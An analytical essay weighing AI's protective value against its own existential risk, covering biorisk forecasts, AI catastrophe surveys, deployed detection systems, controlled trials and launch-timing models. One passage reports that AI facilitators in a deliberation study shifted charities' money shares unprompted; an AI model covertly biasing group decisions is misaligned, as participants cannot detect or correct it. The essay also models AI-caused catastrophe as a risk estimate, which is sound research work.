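The clearest paired forecasts so far are about AI making a danger worse. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

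The study's median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would cancel about nine-tenths of the increase, and none of them requires superintelligence. The comparison lacks a forecast for a world with the screening but without the AI. Screening would presumably have lowered the original 0.3% too, in which case AI's remaining effect is larger than the difference between 0.3% and 0.4%.

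Part of this hypothetical has already come true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The baseline for judging any future system should therefore include the higher risk.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* made a similar comparison with a model and estimated that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Neither estimate can simply be scaled up to a risk of extinction, because an amateur who could make influenza would still be far from making something that could kill everyone.

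*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports the expert panel's survey of May and June 2026, comes closest to forecasting the other dangers with and without rapid AI progress. The survey covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. It compared slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, with rapid progress, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything except AI.

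The institute's summary gives no total risk for slow progress, but it reports that experts attributed roughly 30% of that risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7% and the other dangers account for about 4.7%. So the risk from causes other than AI is around 5% in both scenarios. If the experts had expected rapid progress to remove 80% of this risk, their figure for that scenario should have been below 1%.

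This is a rough calculation from medians that may not be consistent with each other, and the result is sensitive to the 30% share. If the true share were 20%, the other dangers would total 8% with slow progress, and rapid progress would reduce that by three percentage points. The scenarios also differ only in what AI can do by 2030, and the panel expects AGI by about 2050 anyway, so the forecasts mostly compare AI arriving sooner with AI arriving later. Even so, they don't support the 80% assumed in the worked example.

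Questions about deaths also leave out political catastrophes. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When no scenario was specified, the same panel expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about constant.

The panel's next survey covered benefits, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes as health, longevity, wealth and happiness. The survey's forecasts, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy, don't show how many catastrophes AI would prevent.

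### From the lowest estimates to the highest

Like the worked example, the next table assumes that AI removes 80% of engineered risk and dispersal removes 30%; only the starting risk changes. The rows for "all other causes" subtract AI and natural risks from the total. To estimate AI's own risk, the last column uses the tournament's forecasts given AGI and, for Ord, the 20% chance of catastrophe if people build human-level AI.

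| Source of the estimate | Engineered risk | AI's contribution without dispersal | With dispersal | AI's own risk if built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, named causes | 0.08% | 0.07 points | 0.05 points | 1% |
| Superforecasters, all other causes | 0.6% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 1% |
| Experts, named causes | 1.6% | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 6% |
| Experts, all other causes | 3% | 2.4 points | 1.7 points | 6% |
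| Ord | 8.4% | 6.7 points | 4.7 points | 20% |

AI's contribution varies about a hundredfold between the first row and the last, far more than it would under different plausible assumptions about dispersal. But in every row, AI itself poses more risk than it removes. It also poses more than the whole engineered risk, so even an AI that removed all of that risk would lower humanity's chance of surviving the century. AI would be both much more useful and much more dangerous on Ord's figures than on the superforecasters'.

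AI's benefit exceeds its risk, by 6.7 percentage points to 5, if we use Ord's estimate of engineered risk and the AI researchers' median estimate of AI's own risk. But combining a high figure from one source with a low figure from another may produce a view that few forecasters hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk.

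The table covers one century and assumes that people build AI about as safely as the forecasters expected. If humanity survives AI, the AI might keep protecting it for many centuries more. A safer AI would also have a smaller number in the last column.

### How far to trust the forecasts

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on these, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates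 of long-term risk, so we can't yet use these results to decide whether to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI or the experts' 3%.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seem to support the lower figure. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088%. But superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

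The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The biosecurity study had a similar problem. Its organisers invited 1,500 experts, but only 3% completed the survey, which took 5 to 15 hours, according to *There is minimal quality data on expert concern*. The paper considers a smaller survey better designed. In that survey, 13 biosecurity experts were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones.

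How a question is asked can affect an estimate more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. A staff member expected a smaller effect on people used to probabilities, but nobody had tested that at the time. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median date for advanced AI moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines able to do most jobs.

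Answers can also be inconsistent with one another. In July 2023, Mandel collected forecasts from the website Metaculus of what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. The probabilities were 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology, which add up to 109%.

If forecasters exaggerate every small probability by the same factor, correcting for this would still leave AI's own risk larger than the protection it adds. Errors about AI in particular could change the comparison. Both groups in the tournament have already made one such error by underestimating how fast AI would advance, but that could mean AI will protect humanity more than they assumed or endanger it more.

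## Measured help from AI: deployed systems and controlled trials

Forecasts of what AI will add are guesses, but some current systems have records we can check. People already use AI to search for asteroids, watch for outbreaks and predict world events. Researchers have also run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI help.

### Asteroids in old photographs

In 2024 the Asteroid Institute and the University of Washington announced 27,500 possible new asteroids, which they found by searching archived telescope images with an algorithm called THOR. Smithsonian Magazine (2024) reports that all other observatories together had found about 2,300 asteroids that year. But only about 100 of the 27,500 pass close to the Earth's orbit, and the others have almost no bearing on anyone's safety.

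THOR is mostly orbital mechanics, although Smithsonian Magazine describes it as machine learning. Older software usually needs several images of the same patch of sky from one night to link an object's positions into a track. THOR assumes a trial orbit, calculates where an object on that orbit would appear in each image, and looks for specks that move with it. Repeating this for many trial orbits takes a lot of computing, but the method doesn't have to learn from examples. According to the B612 Foundation's *Asteroid Institute and Google Cloud Identify 27,500 New Asteroids*, the institute was still exploring whether Google's AI could check the candidates. People were checking them by hand, which was slowing the work.

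Running the algorithm on images that other software had already searched gives the cleanest measure of what it adds, because any difference in the results comes from the software. The DiRAC Institute's *THOR* describes such a test with observations from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California. THOR recovered 97% of the known objects that the survey had seen at least five times, 1.5 to 2 times as many as existing algorithms did. It would also have discovered nearly 500 new objects if it had been running in 2018, when the survey took the images.

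Since then, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory has started to find asteroids much faster. *Rubin Solar System February 2026 Updates* (2026) lists 19,630 candidate discoveries in one batch, all found by an algorithm called Heliolinc. The University of Washington (2026) reported that by April the Minor Planet Center, which keeps the official list, had confirmed more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects. AURA, the association of universities that helps to run the observatory, says the largest of the 33 is about 500 metres wide and none threatens the Earth.

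Heliolinc, like THOR, relies mainly on the physics of orbits. It can link sightings from different nights, so the telescope doesn't have to return to the same patch of sky as often in one night. The Rubin Observatory's *New Algorithm Developed for Rubin Ensnares its First Asteroid* (2023) announced Heliolinc's first near-Earth discovery, the asteroid 2022 SF289, two years before the telescope released any images. Older software would do badly on Rubin's observing schedule, but without Heliolinc astronomers would have chosen a different schedule. Heliolinc's contribution is therefore only the asteroids they would have missed on that other schedule.

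Astronomers expect Rubin to reveal nearly 90,000 new near-Earth objects, according to Universe Today. The archive search found about 100, or roughly 0.1% of that number. If Rubin would have found most of them anyway during its ten-year survey, THOR's contribution was to find them a few years sooner. That could matter a great deal for an asteroid on course to hit a city in 2030. But it hardly changes the risk of extinction, because surveys had already found about 95% of the asteroids over a kilometre wide.

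### The first alerts about Covid-19

The outbreak in Wuhan is the best-known test of AI disease surveillance. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media for signs of disease. BlueDot, a Toronto company, combines machine learning with review by medical experts. ProMED is a volunteer-led network of specialists who read reports and write alerts themselves. The times for HealthMap and ProMED come from the Associated Press, and the later alerts come from the Hoover Institution's *National Security Task Force May 2021 Report* (2021) and the GDELT Project's *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts*.

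| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019, about 7 p.m. in New York | A ProMED editor begins work on an alert |
| 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap sends an automatic alert |
| About 11:40 p.m. | ProMED publishes a more detailed report |
| 31 December | BlueDot sends its alert |
| 6 January 2020 | The US Centers for Disease Control makes an announcement |
| 9 January | The World Health Organization makes an announcement |
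| Late January | Wuhan stops outbound flights |

BlueDot was six to nine days ahead of the official announcements, a lead that press coverage emphasized at the time. But agencies announce outbreaks well after they first hear of them, and World Health Organization staff had picked up a notice from Wuhan's health authority by 31 December. AI was about half an hour ahead of ProMED, and even that overstates its lead, because the ProMED editor, Marjorie Pollack, had already been at work for four hours when HealthMap sent its alert.

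Pollack also understood what the alert meant. She felt a growing dread as she read an email about a Chinese social media post. HealthMap rated the outbreak 3 out of 5 for seriousness, and its researchers took days to recognise its importance. Fortune (2020) reports that local doctors' posts on ProMED supported HealthMap's warning, and that all the AI alert systems relied on people to investigate each case.

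None of these systems could warn anyone until someone in Wuhan had posted the news online. The doctor Li Wenliang told former classmates about the virus on 30 December, and the local authorities summoned him for questioning within hours. Better software could not have found reports that officials were suppressing. Testing samples in a laboratory and publishing the results would have gained more time than searching the web faster.

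AI's half-hour lead also made no difference to what people did. Flights continued to leave Wuhan for more than three weeks, and the city's mayor estimated that five million people left before the authorities closed off the city. BlueDot may have helped most after the alert, when its founder and Isaac Bogoch, an infectious disease doctor, used flight records to show that Thailand, Japan and Hong Kong received the most passengers from Wuhan. Cases appeared there a few days later. Governments with that information could have screened the right flights, although ordinary statistics might have produced the same list.

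An alert system also has to avoid false alarms. Google began estimating flu levels from people's searches in 2008, but experts criticised the service for overestimating them, and Google closed it in 2015. AP compares automated outbreak alerts to car alarms, which go off so easily that people learn to ignore them. Newer services still leave the final judgement to people. BEACON, which Boston University launched in 2025, uses a language model to help prepare outbreak reports, which human experts then review.

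### Forecasts by machine

AI has made much clearer progress at predicting events. In 2023, GPT-4 did no better than random guessing in a forecasting tournament. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the ForecastBench test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system, the best of them, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

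The superforecasters on the leaderboard made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed record of human performance. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

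If AI only matches superforecasters, it adds little for a government that already employs them. Its advantage is answering far more questions at far lower cost, including ones that nobody would pay a team of experts to consider. ForecastBench doesn't show whether AI could foresee an existential catastrophe, because researchers can score only questions whose answers they will soon know.

Adding people doesn't necessarily improve an AI's forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament to predict which projects would do best on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Teams of humans and AI did no better than the best AI model by itself.

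### Better than what?

A trial's result depends on what the control group could use. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 991 people forecast the answers to six questions about the end of 2023, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Some participants had GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models of the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not give forecasts. Participants with either version of GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24 to 28% smaller than the control group's.

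Surprisingly, the deliberately bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers asked both directly, the bad adviser overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the good one by 20%. A single question about Bitcoin partly explains the similar results. Without that question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%, which is still a lot for bad advice. Perhaps many people mainly needed a specific number to start from, which a table of last year's figures would also have given them.

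An experiment with a different control group found the opposite. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a *Harvard Business Review* study in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast share prices. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked to their peers. Intelligence analysts talk to one another, so this comparison is closer to their situation than one with a weak chatbot. However, both experiments used models that are now well out of date, and results on share prices are weak evidence about forecasting wars.

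### Trials of AI as a mediator

Experiments with ordinary people give some support to the hope that AI could help governments agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a group privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and picks a winner by a simulated vote. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

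To compare this with human mediation, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. These mediators were trained and received a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statements to the human ones 56% of the time. People also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

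This is a real but modest advantage over trained amateurs, and it doesn't show how the system would compare with a professional diplomat. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) quotes the original researchers' view that the main opportunity lies in making deliberation quick, fair and easy to expand, rather than in "superhuman" mediation. Those benefits matter less to two nuclear powers, which can hire a mediator, than to thousands of small groups that can't each do so.

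Live discussion has been harder to improve. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had groups of three decide how to divide real money among charities. The larger of their two studies, with 675 people, compared AI facilitators with no facilitator. The AI did not significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred having it and said it made the discussion more inclusive, but by the researchers' measures, the quieter members spoke no more than before.

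The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had asked the AI to favour any charity, and people trusted the process more in the conditions where this happened. A government considering an AI mediator for a territorial dispute would want to know about such a bias beforehand, and its negotiators' satisfaction would not reveal it.

AI seems to help more when it prepares people for a discussion but takes no part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the control group watched an irrelevant video. Discussion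 quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher with the chatbot than with the video, which would put an average chatbot group above about 62% of the control groups. It was 0.27 standard deviations higher with the chatbot than with the written questions.

This trial is unusually informative because the written questions show that the benefit didn't come merely from stopping to think. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, which is a weakness, though Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings. A more important limitation for existential risk is that participants had almost nothing to lose by being reasonable, while the leaders who most need to reach an agreement may have built their careers on refusing one.

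### Research and laboratory work

People expect AI to contribute most to protection through science, where trials have produced mixed results. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) put 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, compared with 91% for teams that could use ChatGPT as they wished and 37% when ChatGPT did the work with minimal human supervision. Teams without AI also found more of the serious coding errors than the AI-assisted teams did.

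These were the ChatGPT models of 2024, which are far behind those of late 2026. Even so, the 37% has some value. Checking one paper costs hundreds of dollars, so nobody checks most papers. Even a mediocre AI check adds more for those papers than it would for a paper that experts were going to examine anyway.

People working with more recent models don't necessarily produce better research ideas. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research proposals by people working with AI with those by people working with each other. Proposals written with AI scored higher for correctness and soundness, but expert reviewers did not rate them significantly better overall. This is a demanding comparison because AI is measured against a human partner, so a scientist who has no colleague to talk to might gain more.

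In biology, AI has helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on questions and computer exercises. Those with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, while those who also had AI were right more than 17% of the time.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to teach themselves a series of laboratory techniques. Again, everyone had the internet and about half also had leading AI models. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the core series, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, however. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success about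 1.4 times as likely, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a quarter to a 2.6-fold rise. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Such a trial provides evidence about both the risks and the benefits of AI. If AI can't yet teach practical laboratory skills, it helps someone make a weapon less than people feared, and helps a country train staff during an epidemic less than they hoped.

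Trials like these may become harder to run because fewer people are willing to be in the control group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced software developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. It began a larger study with newer tools that August, but a growing number of developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thinks the new data understate AI's benefit. The refusals also show how quickly existing AI has become part of the baseline.

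### Why faster work need not mean less risk

Most of these trials measure how well or how quickly people do one task, but protection against a catastrophe takes many tasks. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest as it was. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It applies when the steps have to happen one after another. The last column of the table shows the limiting case, in which AI does its share of the work instantly.

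| Share of the work that AI speeds up (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A hypothetical vaccine takes 300 days, of which 30 are for design and 270 for trials, manufacturing and approval. AI that made design ten times faster would save 27 days, bringing the total down to 273. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would save only three more days. Halving the other 270 days would save 135.

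The time saved could still be very valuable, depending on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose one person is infected when design begins, and infections double every ten days. There would be about 165 million infections by day 273 and about 1.1 billion by day 300. If infections doubled every week, the disease would have reached all eight billion people by about day 231, and neither vaccine would arrive in time. These estimates ignore that epidemics slow as people become immune, but they show that quarantine and masks can make AI's contribution larger by slowing the disease enough for a faster vaccine to matter. The earlier formula for overlapping protections leaves out this effect.

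The real record fits the example fairly well. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, proposed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Most of the plan involves doing the slow work in advance. Researchers would prepare prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, hospitals would stand ready to run trials, and factories would be able to switch products quickly. AI can help with the prototypes, but in the 300-day example, faster design could save at most 30 of the 200 days that the mission would have to cut.

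Drugs for chronic disease take much longer. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. In September 2026 the company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest stage of testing. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. People first took the drug in a small trial in late 2021, so testing in humans would have lasted about eight years by then. Finding the molecule faster doesn't shorten the time doctors must wait to see whether patients' lungs get worse.

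Speeding up one stage can also create a backlog at the next. THOR produced asteroid candidates faster than people could check them by hand, and AI could similarly suggest ideas faster than laboratory scientists could test them. The extra ideas may include better ones, but scientists would still have to test them before they could help protect anyone.

Bottlenecks limit harm as well as protection. After the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found a much larger effect, with AI making beginners five times as successful. They thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would then be about twice as high. An attacker needs more than laboratory skill, just as a health service needs more than a vaccine design. If AI relieved every bottleneck for both, both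 could act faster, but neither would necessarily gain an advantage.

### What today's results can tell us about stronger AI

A disappointing trial of one model is weak evidence about its successors. GPT-4's forecasts looked random, but within three years AI systems matched superforecasters. Companies launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, according to a post on its lessons by METR (2026). Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, so by the time such a study appears, it describes AI that many people have stopped using. METR adds that even new trials might underestimate AI, because participants are still learning to use it. In the laboratory trial, about 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their experiment to ask what had gone wrong.

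Control-group results go out of date more slowly, and they sometimes limit how much any AI could add. In the social science trial, teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, so even a superintelligence could have added at most six percentage points. In the laboratory trial, over 93% of the beginners without AI failed to finish, which left far more room for improvement. Finding out where unaided people and existing tools already do well therefore helps prepare us to judge systems that nobody has built.

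The bottleneck formula needs care when applied to stronger AI. Today's evidence mostly concerns s, the speed-up on tasks given to AI, but a much more capable system could also raise f by taking over tasks that people now do themselves. If it made 60% of the vaccine work ten times faster, by running factories and handling trial paperwork, the work would take 138 days instead of 300. Reaching 100 days would require the same speed-up on about 74% of the work. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and trials of chatbots can't show that this wait is avoidable.

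The trials are even further from measuring the 80% reduction in risk that the worked example assumes. Researchers can count correct forecasts, agreed statements and finished experiments, but a controlled trial of AI's effect on humanity's survival is impossible because it would require comparing many worlds with and without advanced AI.

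## Models that weigh AI's protection against its own risk over time

If researchers make AI safer every year, delaying its launch reduces the danger from AI itself. But during the delay, people remain exposed to wars and engineered pandemics that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. The break-even risk calculated earlier doesn't account for this tradeoff, because it is based on comparing building AI with going without it for a century. Several models include the timing of the launch.

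### When to stop waiting

One of the simplest is a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom calls minimalist. Let h be the yearly existential risk from everything except AI, and let P be AI's own risk if people launched it today. Safety research lowers that risk at a rate k, so after T years of waiting it is P·e^(−kT). A successful launch ends all the other risks for good. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then

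e^(−hT) · (1 − P·e^(−kT)).

To find the best launch date, we set the rate of change of this expression to zero. If P now stands for AI's risk at the moment of launch, the result is

kP = h(1 − P), or P = h/(h + k).

The left side of the first equation is the AI risk that one more year of research would remove. The right side is the risk that the year would add, which is the chance of some other catastrophe, counted only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded. If h is 0.1% and k is 10%, people should launch when AI's risk has fallen to about 1%. Launching at a risk of 10% would be far too early, because another year would remove about 1 percentage point of AI risk and add only 0.09 points of other risk. If AI's risk started at 20%, people would need to wait about 30 years before launching.

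If safety research stopped working, k would be zero, and under the model's formula the best choice would be to launch AI immediately, however dangerous it was. This is because a constant background risk is certain to destroy humanity eventually, so any chance of ending it is worth taking. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the background risk never falls by other means and that AI would end it completely.

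We can relax both assumptions. Suppose other protections remove a share d of the background risk, and AI removes a share a of the rest. The yearly risk is (1−d)h before the launch and (1−a)(1−d)h afterwards. Each year of delay therefore adds only the difference, a(1−d)h, and humanity bears the remainder whenever it launches. Counting survival up to some distant date, the acceptable AI risk becomes

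P = a(1−d)h / [a(1−d)h + k].

In the worked example, the engineered risk is 8% a century, or about 0.08% a year, and AI removes 80% of the risk that remains after any dispersal. With k at 10%, people should wait until AI's risk falls to 0.64% without dispersal, or to 0.45% if dispersal removes 30% of the engineered risk. Dispersal would justify waiting about three and a half years longer.

These thresholds are about a tenth of the earlier break-even figures of 6.5% and 4.5%. An AI with a 5% risk would be better than going without AI for a century, if there were no dispersal, but much worse than waiting a few years for the same AI.

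### What a year's delay does

McAleese estimates how much delaying superintelligence would reduce the risk from AI and how much risk it would add from other sources. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 might have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which is between Ord's 10% and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible with no safety effort. If solving the AI safety problem takes about 50 years of steady progress, each year of delay removes about 1 percentage point of that risk. The same year adds about 0.003 points of state risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural disasters. McAleese concludes that, if these were the only other dangers, people could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk; the paper's figures imply a total of about 3%.

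Engineered transition risks are a more serious reason to hurry, since McAleese puts them at about 8% for the century, close to the 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is only about 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would still remove about 12 times as much risk as it added. The 0.08 figure may even overstate the risk added by waiting in the next few years, because much of the 8% comes from technologies that nobody has built yet.

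The case for speed is much stronger if the danger is concentrated in time. Suppose the whole 8% fell in a single year, a decade from now. If AI's own risk had dropped to 4% by then, launching it just beforehand would give humanity a 94.5% chance of surviving both, compared with at most 92% if people faced the danger without it. If AI's risk were still 8%, waiting would be better. Launching just beforehand is the better choice only if AI's risk is below 6.5%, the same as the break-even figure for the century, because with a single moment of danger the only choice is whether to face it with AI or without it.

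A rising danger could also justify haste if it rises fast enough. If the yearly engineered risk began at 0.08 points and doubled every decade, it would take about 36 years to reach the 1 point that McAleese expects from a year of safety research. If it doubled every year, it would take less than four. The biosecurity forecasts described earlier are some evidence of a rise, but they also suggest that ordinary safeguards could cancel most of it.

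McAleese's assumption that research reduces the risk in a straight line also affects how long people should wait before launching AI, though not the value of the first year of waiting. If research instead removes a constant share of the risk each year, going from 50% to 49% in the first year implies a k of only 2%. Including state risk, and assuming that AI would end all the other dangers, people should then launch when the risk reaches about 4%, which would take some 126 years. On the straight line, the risk would be gone in 50 years.

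Several of the paper's inputs are out of date. Its example of recent AI is GPT-3, which McAleese considered far too weak to threaten humanity, and most of the forecasts in it put human-level AI around 2040. The starting risk of 50% applies to a superintelligence built with the safety knowledge of 2022. Researchers now have much more capable systems to study and help them, so a year of their work may achieve more than McAleese assumed, although there may also be fewer years left for that work. The figures for other dangers, which Ord reviewed in 2024, are less dated.

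Waiting can also make AI more dangerous. McAleese warns of a "hardware overhang", in which computing power becomes so cheap during a delay that many small groups can build superintelligence. In that case, k would be lower than we would estimate from progress in safety research alone, and could be negative.

### Is standing still dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise earlier models for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. If any risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk by producing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for safety. They find that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

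In a 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain the first effect with a model in which yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If humanity spends 50 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1%, it accumulates about 5% risk, or about 2.5% if it moves through that level twice as fast. If it stays there forever, catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

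The second effect comes from wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speeding up lowers total risk only if the world is on course to become ever safer, and that this result applies only if all the technologies that affect risk speed up together. In one of their examples, a dangerous technology advances while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and accelerating only the technology reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. Launching superintelligence sooner would be this kind of uneven acceleration unless research on controlling it sped up as well.

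By contrast, running a dangerous experiment sooner doesn't change the transition risk it poses, unless running many experiments at once adds danger. In that case, the safest growth rate has an upper limit but stays positive as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

2PM, a business newsletter, draws a much broader conclusion, that pausing technology only prolongs exposure to danger: "Stagnation is only safe if the current world is perfectly safe." This is a fair objection to freezing all technology, but a pause on superintelligence would let researchers go on improving vaccines, asteroid surveys and specialised AI, and the baseline should include those improvements. The danger of stagnation is a reason to continue that work, and it supports building superintelligence only to the extent that the work can't provide the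 protection needed.

### Wealth and longer lives

Most of the benefits people hope to get from AI are unrelated to existential risk, and economists have asked how much danger those benefits could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, compares a world where consumption grows by 2% a year with one where AI raises growth to 10% but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable chance depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI helps people live longer. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

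| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth only | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Each figure is the highest risk of extinction that society should accept. When risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little danger, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives are not subject to that limit. Jones says they are "in the same units" as existential risk, since a person who dies of cancer and one killed by AI lose the same thing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar pattern when the danger builds up gradually as AI makes people richer. A planner whose risk aversion is above 1 tolerates very little danger, however fast the economy grows.

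Protection against other existential risks is in the same units, so we can put it into Jones's formula. Suppose risk aversion is 2 and AI raises growth to 10% and removes 80% of a 0.08% annual risk from engineered threats, but doesn't halve ordinary deaths. The acceptable AI risk then rises from 4.9% to about 8.0%, or to about 7.1% with dispersal. That is a gain of two or three percentage points, compared with about 24 from halving ordinary deaths.

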